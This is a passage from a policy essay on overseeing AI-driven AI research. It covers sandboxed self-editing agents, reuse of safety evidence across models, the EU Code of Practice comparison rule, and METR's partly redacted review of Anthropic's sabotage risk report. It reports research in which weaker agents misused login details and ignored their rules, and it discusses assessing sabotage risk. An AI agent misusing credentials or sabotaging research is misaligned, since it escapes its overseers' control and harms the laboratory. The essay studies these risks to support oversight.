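Researchers who build self-editing agents can take stricter precautions because their experiments are small. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in a sandbox with a time limit on each run, and its archive let the researchers trace every change to the agent that made it.

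A large laboratory can copy some of this, especially the time limits and the record of changes. But an agent that helps train the next model has to work with the laboratory's real code and data. Cutting off that access would make the agent safe only by preventing it from doing its work. The laboratory could instead give it copies and have a person transfer the results, which would reduce the risk but lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

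### Reusing evidence from an earlier model

Assessors would never finish if every checkpoint and successor needed a complete set of new evidence, so companies try to show that old evidence still applies. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the same would be true of future models within a stated scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that argument.

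METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the first Risk Report's claims about automated research covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they did not apply to Mythos Preview. Extending evidence about one model's ability to less capable models is sensible, because if a strong model cannot automate research, a weaker one probably can't either.

It is much less reliable for evidence about restraint. In Liu and Long's experiments on lost safeguards, a weaker model misused login details far more often than a stronger one given the same instructions. A laboratory that moved its research agents to a smaller, cheaper model could stay below every capability threshold and still have more trouble with agents ignoring their rules.

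The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, has a formal rule for such comparisons. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
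- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no more than a negligible amount of risk.
- The company knows of no difference in the model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

The company can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise calls for. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared, and the company must know enough about how that model works.

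This rule suits routine fine-tuning but would seldom suit a successor that AI helped build, because developers usually build successors to get higher scores. The rule also allows minor increases, which could add up over successive versions unless regulators require companies to compare each new version with the original reference model.

### Access, secrecy and cost

Sarma and colleagues looked for policies that would work well whether self-improvement is fast or slow. This is hard partly because nobody systematically reports how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement comes from AI's ideas. Regular figures on all three would be more informative than the share of code a model writes, because a model can write nearly all the code for experiments that people have chosen.

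Such figures would still need checking. If a researcher suggests an experiment in one sentence and an AI works out the details in 20 pages, the laboratory could credit the idea to either one. Outsiders could compare reports from different laboratories only if the laboratories used the same rule for assigning credit.

One way to check is to place outside evaluators inside a company. Anthropic has committed to this as part of its proposal to slow the pace of AI development. McCandlish says METR's study was separate from that commitment but illustrates why evaluators with good access are useful. An embedded evaluator could look at a new model when it finishes training, without first negotiating a new study.

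As a condition of METR's access, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose how much they relied on redacted material. But it acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement far more than they should on a question this important.

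McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a fair reason to keep the methods from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep them from a government agency that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

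Anthropic's planned share sale gives people another reason to want independent checks. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, at a valuation that could reach about $2 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation* reports that Anthropic warned investors in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said it may delay training or restrict releases if its safety measures are insufficient. Such a delay would be expensive for a company that depends on investors, and under its current policy Anthropic largely decides for itself when one is necessary.

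Voluntary access can also end when a company dislikes the results. In METR's earlier pilot study of several companies, until a participant approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The companies could not veto the report as a whole, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

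Close study also takes a lot of skilled work. METR spent 11 weeks on one company, and two of Anthropic's leading experts on measuring the acceleration gave the study much of their time. Repeating such a study every quarter at five laboratories would take 220 weeks of work a year, slightly more than four teams could do. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from the companies, although they let it use their models for free.

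Even a well-funded evaluator would struggle to keep up with new models. The August Risk Report covered events up to 15 July, and METR's review of its section on automated research appeared 16 weeks after that date. If the pace of progress really had doubled, Anthropic's models would have improved in that time as much as they used to in more than seven months. According to The Indian Express, two more unreleased Anthropic models finished training between August and October, while METR was still studying how the company builds its models.
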